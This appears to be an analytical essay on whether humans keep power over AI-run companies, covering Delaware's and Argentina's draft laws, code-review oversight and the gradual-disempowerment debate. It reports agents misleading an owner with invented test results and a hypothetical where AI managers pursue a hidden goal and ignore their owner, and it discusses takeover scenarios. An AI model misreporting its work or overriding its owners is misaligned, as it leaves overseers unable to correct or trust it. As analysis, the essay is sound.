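Ratliff had a real reserve power over the agents whether or not they were honest, because they could not work without credits. But he depended on their honesty to use that power well. An owner who reads that testing has gone splendidly has a reason to buy more credits. If the tests never took place, her agents have in effect obtained the money by deceiving her, whether or not they meant to. Ratliff could see from the credits used what the agents had cost, but he needed some other way to find out what they had done.

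ClawBank, which sells services for AI agents, claims that its agent formed a company in Ohio, and it has an obvious interest in saying so. Even if the claim is true, registering a company is much easier than running one. The claim also doesn't show who chose the company's purpose or who could overrule the agent afterwards, which are separate questions from who would be in charge legally.

### Approving more than anyone can read

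All these businesses are small enough for a handful of people to follow most of what happens. Software development gives a better idea of supervision at scale, because programmers have long had to approve one another's changes before merging them into a shared code base. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026), a study of 802 developers, found that output doubled while the share of changes that reviewers merged and the share later undone both stayed steady.

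These rates would appear if the AI-written changes were about as good as the old ones and reviewers had found quicker ways to check them, but they would also appear if reviewers had stopped understanding what they approved.

The share of changes merged doesn't show whether a reviewer read them. A careful reviewer might reject 20 changes in every 100 after reading them all and finding mistakes, while a colleague reads nothing and rejects the 20 that fail an automatic test. Both merge 80 per cent, but only the first could explain what she let through. If the number of changes doubles and the careful reviewer's hours stay the same, she has half as long for each, and she may start relying on the test alone without any change in the merged share.

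The reverted share is harder to interpret than it looks, because somebody has to notice a fault before undoing it. If developers revert only faulty changes, then:

reverted share = share of merged changes that are faulty × share of those faults that somebody finds and undoes

Some invented figures show how a steady rate can hide a large change.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 100 | 200 |
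| Share that are faulty | 5% | 10% |
| Share of faults found and undone | 80% | 40% |
| Changes reverted | 4 | 8 |
| Reverted share | 4% | 4% |
| Faulty changes left in the code | 1 | 12 |

The reverted share could be 4 per cent both times even if the code now contained twelve times as many undiscovered faults. He and colleagues' steady rates don't show that this happened, but they can't rule it out. A better test would be to slip known faults into the changes and count how many the reviewers catch, or to ask reviewers what a change will do before anyone runs it.

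If an owner's managers are well aligned with her, she will approve nearly everything they propose whether she checks all of it or none, so her approval rate alone doesn't show how much she checks. The same problem applies to Anthropic's rule that a human must confirm every purchase. The company doesn't report how often the human refused, and even a refusal rate would be weak evidence of how closely anyone had looked.

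Supervisors may also find out what agents have done too late to prevent it. In July 2026, OpenAI learned only afterwards what a group of its agents had done to another company. It could still pause training, and later did.

### How far the cases reach

Andon Labs can close its shop for the price of the remaining lease without leaving any town short of food. It employs the workers itself and guarantees their pay, so even they don't depend on Luna's judgement alone. In September 2026, the lab began offering Pion, the platform behind its businesses, to other people who want agents to run their organisations. These owners may lack the lab's expertise and its interest in reading the logs, and other people could come to depend on some of their businesses.

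| Case | How humans kept a hold on it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | They wrote the profit goal, handled the goods and corrected mistakes | Whether owners could correct a firm whose customers don't know how it works |
| Andon Market | The lab reviewed the dismissal and could change the instructions | Whether it would keep control if the shop made money and others relied on it |
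| HurumoAI | Ratliff shut the agents down when they ran through their credits | Whether an owner would stop agents whose invented results looked profitable |
| ClawBank's Ohio company | The vendor's claim doesn't settle this | Who directs the company, even if the claim is true |
| He and colleagues' developers | Reviewers still merged or rejected changes | Whether they understood what they merged |
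| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | The company could pause training afterwards | Whether a firm that can't afford a pause would make one |

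## Whom does the law put in charge of a company run by AI?

Andon Labs signed the lease on Luna's shop and employs the staff, so anyone with a complaint about Luna knows whom to sue. Lawmakers in Delaware and Argentina are considering a different arrangement, in which an AI system would legally manage a company that holds property and signs contracts in its own name. Such a law has to specify who owns the company and who pays for any harm it does, but it can do this without determining who has power over what the company does.

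### What Delaware's draft lets the owner decide

Delaware's company law matters far beyond the state because nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). In June 2026 a state committee proposed a new type of business, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), in *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026). Chapter 80 would create a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which officials may exempt a business from particular rules. Chapter 81 sets out how AICs would work.

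Under chapter 81, each company has a single "member", who owns it, and a "manager", which must be an AI agent. The draft defines an AI agent as software that makes autonomous decisions and acts on "specific, predetermined goals" without routine human supervision. The goals don't have to be the owner's, so the freight managers in version C, with their leftover tonnage target, would meet the definition, as would the faithful managers in version A.

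The draft divides the decisions as follows.

| Matter | AI manager | Member |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business | Runs it | Runs it only while there is no manager |
| Lawsuits to enforce the company's rights | Cannot start one | Alone can start one |
| Paying out profits | Can decide | Can decide |
| The company's stated purpose | Has to stay within it | Can change it |
| The manager's training and abilities | Not addressed | Can change them |
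| Records | Has to record every action it takes | Can read all of them |
| Closing the company | No right to do so | Can decide |

The bill leaves the owner with more control over lawsuits than its supporters suggest. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file and defend lawsuits. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez 2026), by the founder of the legal AI company Norm Ai and Delaware's Secretary of State, likewise describes a company that can sue at its agent's direction. Under the June text, only the member could bring a case in the company's name.

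The owner has less authority over ordinary business, though, than in most companies. The operating agreement (the company's internal rules) cannot change the rule that the AI manager runs the business. Owning the company doesn't entitle her to promise a shopkeeper a delivery in its name. If she removes the manager, she has to run the company herself until she appoints another AI agent, which she must do within 30 days. To go on planning the routes herself, she would need a different kind of company.

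The draft still gives her several ways to try to reopen the hill route:

- She could retrain the manager.
- She could rewrite the company's stated purpose so that it covers only deliveries to the hill towns.
- She could add a promise to serve the towns to the operating agreement, which the manager has to follow. Lawyers might dispute this one, because an instruction about a particular route could look like an attempt to take over the manager's job.

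In version B, any of these might well work. In version C, retraining helps only if somebody can find the tonnage target, and the other two help only if the managers obey documents. If they don't, she can sue her own company for breaking its operating agreement, and the agreement cannot take that right away. But she would then depend on the managers who ignored the agreement to carry out the court's order.

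### Who pays, and for what

The owner's liability and her control depend on different facts. Under the Delaware General Assembly draft, she doesn't owe the company's debts merely because she is its member. An injured person also can't hold her liable by arguing that the company was her instrument or agent, as long as the company had enough capital at the time. She is liable if she used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or if she caused or allowed it to do business that she knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose.

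Suppose one of the lorries crashes into a shop. The company has to pay, and the owner doesn't if the company had enough capital. But if the managers began selling life insurance and she failed to notice, she might be liable herself. This holds in versions A, B and C, because these rules don't depend on whether the managers respond to what she wants.

The rules on capital could make her pay more than critics of the bill expect. A company is adequately capitalised only if, among other things, its assets exceed its liabilities plus a minimum set by the Secretary of State. The member must add capital whenever needed to keep it adequately capitalised, and the company's creditors can enforce this duty. Suppose the freight company has $1 million in assets and no debts, the minimum is $200,000, and a court orders the company to pay $3 million for the crash. It now needs more than $3.2 million in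 assets so, read literally, the draft requires the owner to add about $2.2 million. But another clause protects her from paying the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise".

A court would have to reconcile the two clauses. If the duty to add capital prevails, the owner pays for an accident she may have been unable to prevent, but if her protection prevails, the shopkeeper may go without most of his compensation.

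Most critics expect the protection to prevail. The law professor Andrew Baker thinks the likely result is an "overly generous liability shield" (quoted from the *Financial Times* in TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*). State Representative Frank Burns fears that it would encourage people to use riskier models. These are good objections, but they depend on owners having some power, at least over which AI agent they choose. The threat of damages can't make an owner choose more carefully if she can't tell a careful agent from a reckless one.

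Under the draft, courts would also presume that the AI agent and the company know whatever the agent has stored or can derive from its design and training. They would presume that the agent intended its actions and any consequences a prudent person would have foreseen. So if the managers in version C closed the hill route and the shops failed, courts would presume that the managers had intended the shops to fail, although they were only moving tonnage.

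Lawyers have good reason to want such a rule, because it spares the shopkeeper from having to prove what happened inside the software. But it doesn't settle whether the managers are agents, just as treating a corporation as a legal person doesn't show that it has a mind. The presumption of knowledge doesn't extend to the owner, so the law could treat a company as knowing many things that no human knows.

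### The trial puts another organisation in between

Chapter 81 allows a human to be the member. During the trial, however, chapter 80 takes precedence, and it requires an applicant to be an "entity" organised under Delaware law, which the draft defines to exclude individuals. The owner of the freight company would therefore have to set up another company, such as an ordinary limited liability company, to own the AIC. One AIC may not own another, but the owner can still have a chain of ordinary companies between her and the lorries.

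A strict individualist will look past the chain of ownership and treat the woman at the end of it as the one in charge, which is easy enough when she is the only owner. If 101 people own the holding company, they have to agree before it can use any of its rights as a member, and the earlier problems of voting and noticing arise again one level up.

The chain also makes the AI company less dependent on the life of any one human. If a human member dies, she automatically stops being the member, and a company without a member has to dissolve. The operating agreement can't override this. But a holding company continues to exist when its shareholder dies, so if the owner died during the trial, the AI managers could carry on while her heirs worked out what she had owned.

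To enter the trial, the applicant must swear that it has "the technical and operational ability to terminate" its AI agent when the trial ends, or sooner if officials suspend it. This is close to a legal requirement of reserve power, but the draft doesn't require the applicant to demonstrate the ability. Also, an owner who can stop her managers may still fail to notice when she should, or have nobody to replace them with.

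The committee that admits applicants must also find that the applicant shows an "adequate understanding" of the innovation under test. The draft doesn't define "adequate", but it defines an innovation as the use of an AI agent to do business in a novel way. An applicant can understand that in outline without being able to explain any particular contract the agent signs. The committee normally has 30 days from the application to decide, so it would decide before the agent had done any business in the trial. A version C freight company might pass if its owner could describe the lorries, the pricing and the plan for shutting down, and nobody yet had reason to suspect the tonnage target.

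Officials could afterwards inspect the company's records on request. The Secretary of State could suspend a participant immediately and order its AI company to dissolve on reasonable grounds, including harm to the interests of the state or its residents. The companies could do business only with other entities, so an incorporated hill shop could use the freight service but a private customer could not. State Representative Krista Griffith, who sits on the subcommittee behind the draft, says a lawyer would also review the agents' logs, but the June text contains no such rule.

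### Where the bill stands

Delaware's legislature has not considered the bill. According to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), the state's AI Commission still had questions in late October and had not sent the draft to the governor or the legislature. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), from the law firm Fasken, reported on 30 November that the bill was pending the legislature's return in January 2027. If the bill passes, the trial will run for 30 months, with up to 24 months for each test, and the act will expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extends it.

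On 26 October, James Comer, the Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer. He was concerned that the proposal could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from "responsibility for reckless harmful actions", and that hidden interests could use the rules to lock out competitors, according to WHYY News' *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies*. He asked for documents going back to January 2025, including internal AI chat logs, by 9 November.

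In his letter, Comer drew attention to the partnership Norm Ai leads to develop rules for industry. Delaware Public Media found that the state had paid Norm Ai $10,000 for consulting in September. Meyer objected to the timing, a few days before an election, and said the state would wait for "the political winds" to die down. Comer's inquiry may not last much longer, because Democrats take control of the House on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

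Comer and the bill's supporters disagree about whether the bill would make anyone answer for harm. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez believe that a registered company gives injured people a "defined target" for damages, while Comer suspects that it would protect the people behind the company. Either could be right in versions A, B and C. A fully funded company could pay every victim promptly even if its owner could not change its routes.

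### Argentina's company without shareholders

President Javier Milei's government has sent Argentina's Congress a bill for "non-human corporations", which would not need human shareholders. AI agents or robots could run such a company, hold its assets and sign its contracts. But in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in July that, according to legal analyses of the draft, even the most autonomous form would need two humans. A legal representative would bind the company whenever an act needs a person's signature, and a promoter would have unlimited liability for the company's obligations at its formation.

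Delaware's draft requires a company to have an owner (the member) and protects her from most of its debts. Argentina's bill allows a company without an owner, but gives its promoter unlimited liability for what the company owes when it is formed. This doesn't show that the promoter has more power than the Delaware member, because he can be liable for those debts without having any influence over the company's decisions five years later.

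The representative might have some power, depending on whether he is free to refuse. If the freight company needed his signature to buy a depot and he could withhold it, he would have a veto like that of Pettit's doorkeeper. If he had to sign whatever the managers sent him, his signature would be closer to a formality. Either way, he would have no say over which lorry went where, unless that too needed a signature. If he also has no right to the profits and can't sell or close the company, he isn't an owner, and a defender of the reductive reading would need some other reason to attribute the company's power to him.

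### A company with no members

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that existing US law might already allow a company to have no members at all. His starting point, as Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, summarise it, is that company law can separate an organisation's decision procedures from any natural person. The method has three steps:

1. A founder sets up a limited liability company with herself as the only member.
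2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company will do whatever a certain piece of software determines.
3. She resigns, and nobody replaces her.

If the company survives the third step, it is a legal person that owns property and makes contracts while software determines what it does. State laws commonly dissolve a company that goes without members for a set period. Bayern's argument therefore depends on finding a state where the founder can override that rule in the operating agreement. In a related 2023 essay in *Science*, Nay argued that the law of several states doesn't clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge.

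Even where the law doesn't clearly prevent a business without people, a judge could easily decide that legislators writing rules for people's businesses never meant to permit one. A legislature could also rule out such businesses in a sentence or two. Delaware's draft does so for its own AI companies by dissolving any that has no member and forbidding the operating agreement to say otherwise.

The company would also need a bank account and computing power, and the firms that sell these might insist on dealing with a human. Desai and Riedl, whom Arbel and colleagues cite, argue that existing technical and commercial infrastructure already does a good deal to restrain troublesome AI agents. Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, objects to such companies because they might work too well. He wants to ban algorithms from running businesses because he expects them to be useful mostly for crime,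 and he worries that such companies would move to whichever jurisdiction regulates them least.

Bayern's method is a useful test of the reductive reading, even if no court ever accepts it. Suppose the owner of the freight company resigns by this method. The next day, the lorries follow the same routes and the hill shops depend on them as much as before. According to the reductive reading, the company's power was nothing more than its owner's power. Since the company now has no owner, its power over the shopkeepers must have vanished, even though they would notice no difference.

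In version A, the managers followed the owner's wishes until the resignation. If they now follow only the written agreement, nobody can change the route just by wanting to. In version C, the company loses only an owner with the right to close it, and the shopkeepers' position is otherwise the same. The defender could reply that in version C the company never had power over the shopkeepers and only affected them. That is consistent, but the defender would then have to give up the claim that the owner held the power on Monday.

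If he instead looks for a human outside the company, he will find that the founder has given up her control. Whoever runs the data centre that hosts the software can stop the company, as can the model supplier and the bank, but none of them runs it.

### An owner for every AI company

Arbel and colleagues propose almost the opposite of a memberless company. AI systems would run their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, but the law would require it to have identifiable human owners. They want the A-corp to solve two problems of identification. "Thin" identification links each action of an AI system to a human who may have to answer for it. "Thick" identification distinguishes AI agents by their goals, so that courts can penalise the right one. They compare the second problem to punishing one twin for what the other did, which won't deter the guilty twin if she doesn't care about her sister.

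The owner would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which could then grant narrower permissions to other AI systems. Without the certificate, nothing these AIs did would legally count as an act of the company. Owners would have to disclose their identities, which many states don't require for an ordinary limited liability company.

Arbel and colleagues' proposal requires a human owner, but they don't expect her to make the decisions. They say people who use AI agents have "nominal control", because they could review every step or shut the agent down but usually let it finish in its own way. They also think holding only the humans liable would be a mistake, just as it would be perverse to sue Wal-Mart over an employee's killing spree and leave the employee alone. They therefore want the law to give the AI systems their own incentives.

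Those incentives would work through the company's property. The AI managers need money and computing power to pursue any goal, so they have a reason to avoid fines and to keep out AI systems with other goals. Companies that do this badly will run out of resources. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the surviving companies will each pursue a coherent set of goals, which will generally match those of their top AI managers. They don't claim that these goals will match the owners'. For example, a freight company that aimed to carry as much tonnage as possible could survive very well if heavy loads paid enough.

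If the theory is right, courts might influence the managers in version C more than the owner can. A large award of damages leaves less money for lorries, so managers who care only about tonnage would still have a reason to avoid crashes. The threat of damages wouldn't reopen the hill route, because closing it breaks no law. But a legislature could require the only carrier in a region to serve every town, and fine it heavily when it didn't. Managers that ignored their own company's owner might then resume deliveries to the towns. The humans with power over the route would in that case be legislators and judges, whom the reductive reading leaves out because they are not in the company.

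Arbel and colleagues list "AI Oligarchy and Gradual Disempowerment" among the objections to their proposal. Human ownership partly answers this objection, since it gives people a legal claim to the profits and identifies the owners to the courts, but it does less to address who holds power. One person could own thousands of A-corps, and naming her in a public register would not reduce her power. If thousands of owners each had managers like those in version C, the owners would be listed in the register but have little say in the economy they owned.

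A hill shopkeeper who looked up the freight company in such a register of owners would find someone to sue if it broke a contract with him. The owner might also be able to close the company, but that would not bring his deliveries back. The register would not show whether she could reopen the route, because that depends on what the managers would do if she asked them.

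## Could the last human owners lose their power too?

Version C of the freight company is a thought experiment, and several researchers doubt that firms like it will ever become widespread. Tom Davidson, for example, expects gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces human work and judgement, to leave power with a few humans unless AI is misaligned. He gives his reasons in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes he calls very rough and wrote after spending a couple of days with Kulveit and colleagues' paper.

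He begins by arguing that if AI does all the work, people will stop earning wages, and income will go by default to the small fraction of humans who own capital. They can have superhuman AI invest it for them. AI systems might earn wages too, but because they can be copied quickly, competition could push their pay down to the cost of the computers they run on, leaving them nothing to save. If they earned more, governments could tax their wages at over 50 per cent and give the money to people.

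Davidson thinks people with much more money than AI systems would also keep their influence over culture, because they would decide what to buy. As for the state, he notes that only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and asks why the dozens of people in charge of them would compete so hard that they all lost power, when truthful AI advisers could warn them in time. He guesses that, with technical alignment solved, the disempowerment of all humans is a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. If those dangers had a 20 per cent chance, the disempowerment of all humans would have about a 2 per cent chance.

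Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar objection in the comments on Kulveit and colleagues' paper. He argued that companies today mostly work for their shareholders' benefit, which is why people are happy to buy shares. If AI ran the companies, he would expect shareholders to get most of the surplus and spend it however they liked. He asked for a story, plausible at every step, in which power ends up with AI systems whose values no human endorses, rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* considers gradual disempowerment a problem but not an existential threat by itself, and says that Roger and Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, share this view.

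One of the paper's authors replied to Roger that shareholders already have little idea what their companies are doing, and that many chief executives don't understand most of it either. But ignorance alone doesn't make an owner powerless, as the comparison with surgeons showed. Roger's point about spending is also stronger than it looks, because even the managers in version C need money to buy lorries, so they would probably take a well-paid order to carry goods to the hills. If humans held nearly all the money, AI-run firms might respond to them as customers even if no firm responded to its owner. That influence would then depend on whether humans kept the money.

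### Will today's owners own tomorrow's capital?

In the comments on Davidson's notes, Jan Kulveit refers him to an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares future human owners to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital, mainly farmland, and controlled politics. They could also afford the huge investments the new industries needed better than anyone else. Yet within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players or irrelevant. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, makes the same comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin, and adds that the aristocrats could see what was happening.

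Millidge offers several explanations. Factories and railways were new kinds of capital, and knowing about farmland was little help in choosing among them. An aristocrat could not buy a share of the whole economy, because most of the growth went to new firms, and many grew from a small loan by reinvesting their profits. Landlords also knew roughly what a field would yield, so they could charge a farmer nearly all of the surplus. They had much less idea what a factory on the same field would earn, and the industrialist kept what it earned above the rent. Finally, investors who did back the new firms knew less about them than the managers did.

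Small losses of this kind compound. Suppose that the economy doubles in size, that existing owners get half of the new wealth in proportion to what they already have, and that newcomers get the other half. The original owners' wealth grows by 50 per cent while the economy grows by 100 per cent, so their share falls by a quarter. After ten doublings:

original owners' wealth = 1.5^10 ≈ 58 times what it was

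original owners' share = 0.75^10 ≈ 6 per cent

The last human owners would be far richer but own very little of the economy. Only their wealth matters for buying things that become cheaper to make, such as lorries, but their share of the economy matters more for things in fixed supply, such as the one road over the pass, because the newcomers could outbid them.

But the history supports only part of Millidge's conclusion, because the aristocrats lost ground to industrialists and workers, who were also human. For humans as a whole to lose their share, AI systems would have to keep some of the wealth they create. Davidson doesn't see why competition would lead to this, since an owner can stay competitive by letting her AI make as much money as possible without supervision and then keeping the proceeds. Millidge himself sees little direct economic incentive to build AI agents that are independent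 of human wishes. He expects them to arise from mistakes, hostile people or a gradual increase in autonomy. Without such agents, his argument implies only that some human oligarchs will replace others.

A critic also objected to Davidson's point about AI wages, replying that the same reasoning would prove that companies can never grow, because competition would leave them only enough revenue to cover their costs. But some companies earn more than their costs, invest the difference and gain lasting advantages from their size. Davidson accepted that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to the limit, but still expected them to come close.

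The same critic suggested that AI systems could blur the line between their own consumption and business spending. The managers in version C could do this without being paid. If they spent all the revenue on lorries that nobody needs, the accounts would show heavy investment. The owner would still own everything and no AI would have a bank account, but the economy would be producing what the managers want. Davidson called this a distinctive way for the economy to tip towards AI preferences. It is also the best answer to his claim that all the income will go to humans, because an owner has very little to spend if her managers always reinvest her income.

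Kulveit adds that property rights depend on a state that enforces them. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does today, since owners already depend completely on the state. Someone replied on Kulveit's behalf that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This gives people without wages a good reason to worry about the state, but it doesn't show that the state would turn against the richest owners.

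The same person pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way, at the time, to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with AI to advise them. Davidson thought this favoured concentration among the humans who were allowed to invest. He seems right, because excluding most people doesn't transfer their share to machines, which usually can't invest either.

### What happened to the kings

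Kulveit's reply on political office uses the British crown as an example. The tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from a chain of organisations that began collecting customs in about the 13th century. Early kings had a large say in what these bodies collected and could spend the money. Today the authority still collects in the king's name, but he has almost no say in what it collects or how the money is spent. Kulveit thinks the heads of states and large companies are often in a similar position, serving the organisation more than they control it.

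Kulveit expects AI systems to serve the organisation as well. If the US government's AI systems were loyal to the state, human officials would come to approve whatever the systems proposed. If they were loyal to the president, the country would become a personal dictatorship, which he thinks both the state and its citizens would fight. So he doubts that solving alignment would let the people in office keep the power they have now.

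A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power gently. Charles I tried to govern against Parliament and was executed. James II tried again and lost his throne to a successor who gave up most of the royal powers. The American colonies rebelled, and the French executed Louis XVI. According to the commenter, later British kings gave up the rest peacefully because they had seen what happened to the others. The AI equivalent would be AI systems violently taking over some countries and the rest then surrendering, which is much closer to the usual picture of an AI takeover.

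Another commenter thought medieval kings were never as powerful as their titles suggested. They depended on wealthy lords, who could remove a king they disliked enough but accepted the royal court because it settled their disputes. Once kings came closer to the absolute power they had always claimed, the lords had less reason to put up with them.

Both objections weaken the comparison as a forecast, because they show that other people took the kings' power and often had to fight for it. But they don't weaken it as an argument against the reductive reading. Taxes are still levied in the king's name centuries after the decisions passed to other people, so we can't infer who decides from the name on a title deed either.

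Davidson asks why the people in office wouldn't see their disempowerment coming and change the AI's goals. This is a good question about a company's sole owner, who can change them without anyone's agreement. A president would find it harder, because the rules that stop her from making herself a dictator should also stop her from rewriting the government's AI as she pleases. A legislature or a court might have to agree. Constitutional checks could therefore protect citizens from an oligarch but also make the AI's goals very hard for any human to change.

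### When every company has to keep up

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, describes how owners could lose control through competition in a story he calls the "production web". Companies first use AI to assist their managers, then to replace them. The fully automated companies outcompete those that still wait for people to decide, and they trade more and more with one another. Their human boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving anyone, and a company that slowed down to find out would lose business to the rest. Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and breathable air.

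Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, because the outcome would be much the same whichever companies took part. The idea resembles the test of changing a company's owner to see whether its conduct changes, but Critch imagines changing the companies instead. If one freight company shut down to save the air, another would take over its contracts.

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, replied that a story like this requires the AI systems to be misaligned with the people they work for. Shareholders don't want to suffocate, so if every company's AI chief executive were loyal to its shareholders, the chief executives would notice where things were heading and coordinate to prevent it.

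Christiano has also set out a more general argument, known as the strategy-stealing assumption. Whatever an AI with its own aims might do to gain influence, people with equally capable and loyal AI could do too, so they should keep roughly the share of influence they started with. He allows for some slippage. Suppose an unaligned AI has 1 per cent of the world's resources and spends all of it on influencing the long-term future, while humans have 99 per cent and spend only a tenth of it that way. The AI's share of that influence is then:

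1 / (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9 per cent

Humans have lost about 8 percentage points by spending on other things, but Christiano considers this a one-time loss, not the start of a decline to zero.

Whether he is right depends a great deal on whether keeping AI loyal sets a group back once or every year. One of Kulveit's co-authors described the worry to Greenblatt as a contest between two groups. One tells its AI to make the group as powerful as possible, and the other adds the condition that its humans are sure to stay in charge. If only the more powerful group survives, the co-author expects it to be the one that left out the condition. Greenblatt asked why only one group could survive, and thought that keeping humans in charge would set a group back only once.

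This can make a large difference. For example, two freight companies start at the same size, and one grows by 20 per cent a year.

| What loyalty to the owner costs the other company | Its share after 10 years | Its share after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| One year's growth, once | 45% | 45% |
| 5 percentage points of growth every year | 40% | 11% |

Keeping an unprofitable hill route open is a yearly cost. Davidson suggests avoiding such costs by letting the AI make as much money as possible now and spend it on what the owner wants later. An owner with loyal managers could then keep pace with any rival. But the shops in the hills can't wait 50 years for their deliveries. The owner also couldn't tell from her managers' behaviour during those years whether they would ever pay out, because loyal managers who were saving up would act just like the managers in version B. One of the paper's authors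 expects that checking AI systems thoroughly will be very expensive, and that people who skip the checks will win.

### Can a few powerful people make a deal?

Davidson thinks a small elite could easily coordinate because they would face the same choice many times. Suppose that two AI companies each earn 3 a year if both hold back, and 1 if both race. A company that races while the other holds back earns 5, but the other races every year after that. Holding back is worthwhile if:

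3 / (1 − d) ≥ 5 + d / (1 − d)

where d is how much a company values next year's earnings compared with this year's. This holds if d is at least 0.5, so even a fairly impatient company would keep the deal, provided that it trusts the other to do the same.

The calculation changes if breaking the deal once wins for good. The winner then earns 5 every year, which is better than 3 however patient the players are. A race to build the most capable AI may be like this, or those taking part may at least believe it is, and then the comparison with a repeated game gives little reason to expect the deal to hold. One of the paper's authors adds that even people who want a deal may fail to agree on how to divide the gains. He also suggests that some may knowingly accept a bad long-term bargain, such as being rich and powerful for a hundred years and letting their AI do as it pleases with their domain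 afterwards.

Good advice might not help them much, either. Critics asked Davidson why political leaders so often appoint bad advisers and listen to them when better ones are available. The researcher Steven Byrnes calls this pattern the "conservation of wisdom", meaning that unwise people won't become wise by having an AI satisfy their preferences. Good advice would help Christiano's shareholders only if they preferred the truth and their long-term interests to what they would like to hear. If half of them let their AI negotiate a treaty against racing and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race will continue.

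Byrnes also considers AI that steers people towards wiser preferences. It might well save them, but he worries that they would no longer really be in control. The owner of the freight company would face the same choice between safety and control if her managers could protect her only by changing her preferences.

### Who decides what the owners want?

Davidson expects the market to limit how far AI-made culture can work against people. AI may produce most of what people read and watch, but people with money will decide what to consume. People who fall for harmful products will visibly do badly and lose status and influence, while others will copy the people who flourish.

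Kulveit replies that economists usually take consumers' preferences as given, whereas culture does much to create them. He thinks anonymous Twitter accounts run by people with almost no money influence Elon Musk's views, even though Musk is more than ten million times richer. Davidson answers that humans would own the AI systems that make culture, and that a fashion that left Musk constantly addicted to his phone would not spread for long. The reply is that people already own companies that compete to produce clickbait, and that owning an AI is no reason to stop it from producing more.

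In the freight company, the owner would pass the test of responsiveness even if culture had shaped her wants. Suppose that after a few years of AI-written films about the beauty of empty valleys, she decides that the hill towns ought to close. The managers in version A shut the route at once, and they would have kept it open if she had felt otherwise. She therefore has power over the route, but whoever influenced her has some too. If that was many competing AI systems with no shared plan, nobody may have intended her to want the towns closed.

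The commenter who objected about the kings offered some hope. Louis XVI's court read Voltaire, who was hostile to it, because none of the few writers who favoured the aristocracy was nearly as witty. AI might make wit easy to produce. Even if groups that favour humans paid for only 1 per cent of the AI systems producing culture, their work might be about as engaging as the rest, and people might prefer it. This is plausible for entertainment, but it assumes that people like to hear that they should keep control, when they might prefer to hear that they can relax.

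Davidson also points out that culture often changes because an older generation dies, which might stop if people live much longer. A critic answered that old people tend to lose their influence well before they die, as they leave work and lose touch with those who make culture. The owner in version A, who retired from the freight business long ago, already fits that description.

### Aligned with whom?

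The two sides mean different things by "solving alignment". Greenblatt is sceptical of gradual disempowerment if AI does what its designers intend at little extra cost, and he pictures each person with a loyal AI representative. Kulveit roughly means AI that does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. He thinks gradual disempowerment could happen even with such AI, though not with AI that carried out the considered will of humanity. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, likewise expects people to hand over more and more power even if AI is aligned with its user and developer.

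The confusion also affects the forecasts. Davidson first replied that AI meeting Kulveit's standard would worry him much less than AI that seeks power. Someone asked whether AI meeting that standard would seek power at all. Davidson then agreed that he had actually meant that, if gradual disempowerment is a concern only when AI meets the standard, it worries him much less overall than AI that seeks power.

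For the freight company, each meaning of "aligned" gives a different result.

| The managers are aligned with | What they do about the hill route | Version | Can the owner change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's wants | Keep it open while she wants it | A | Yes, by changing her mind |
| The company's profit | Close it when it loses money | B | Perhaps, if she finds out and complains |
| The company's size | Whatever moves the most freight | C | No |
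| The developer's wants | Whatever the developer wants | A, B or C | Only if the developer lets her |
| Humanity's interests | Keep it open if the towns need it enough | Looks like A | No, if the towns would suffer |

People who say an AI serves "the firm" usually mean version B. But a firm can have its own interests, such as growth or survival, that no longer depend on anybody's profit. Managers that served those interests faithfully would give the owner version C. The software would be working as intended, so there would be no leftover target to find. Solving alignment with the firm could therefore still leave every owner powerless.

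Managers aligned with humanity would keep the hill route open, as in version A, which would please this owner. But they would also keep it open if a greedy nephew owned the firm. The humans in the hills would be better off, but the owner would have less power than with managers who served only her. So Davidson's forecast that power will concentrate among owners assumes that somebody solves alignment for the owners in particular.

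Kulveit and colleagues have a reason to expect alignment with institutions instead. *Position*, a version of their paper for a machine-learning conference, distinguishes explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice from an implicit alignment that comes from institutions' reliance on people. A company run only for profit still has to keep its workers alive and willing to work, and it can't easily do things that all of them refuse to do. The freight company has lost that restraint completely, because it has no human drivers who could refuse an order that would leave a town without food. The loss of that restraint explains why past companies are a poor guide, but it doesn't show that the AI managers will serve the company rather than the owner who can replace them.

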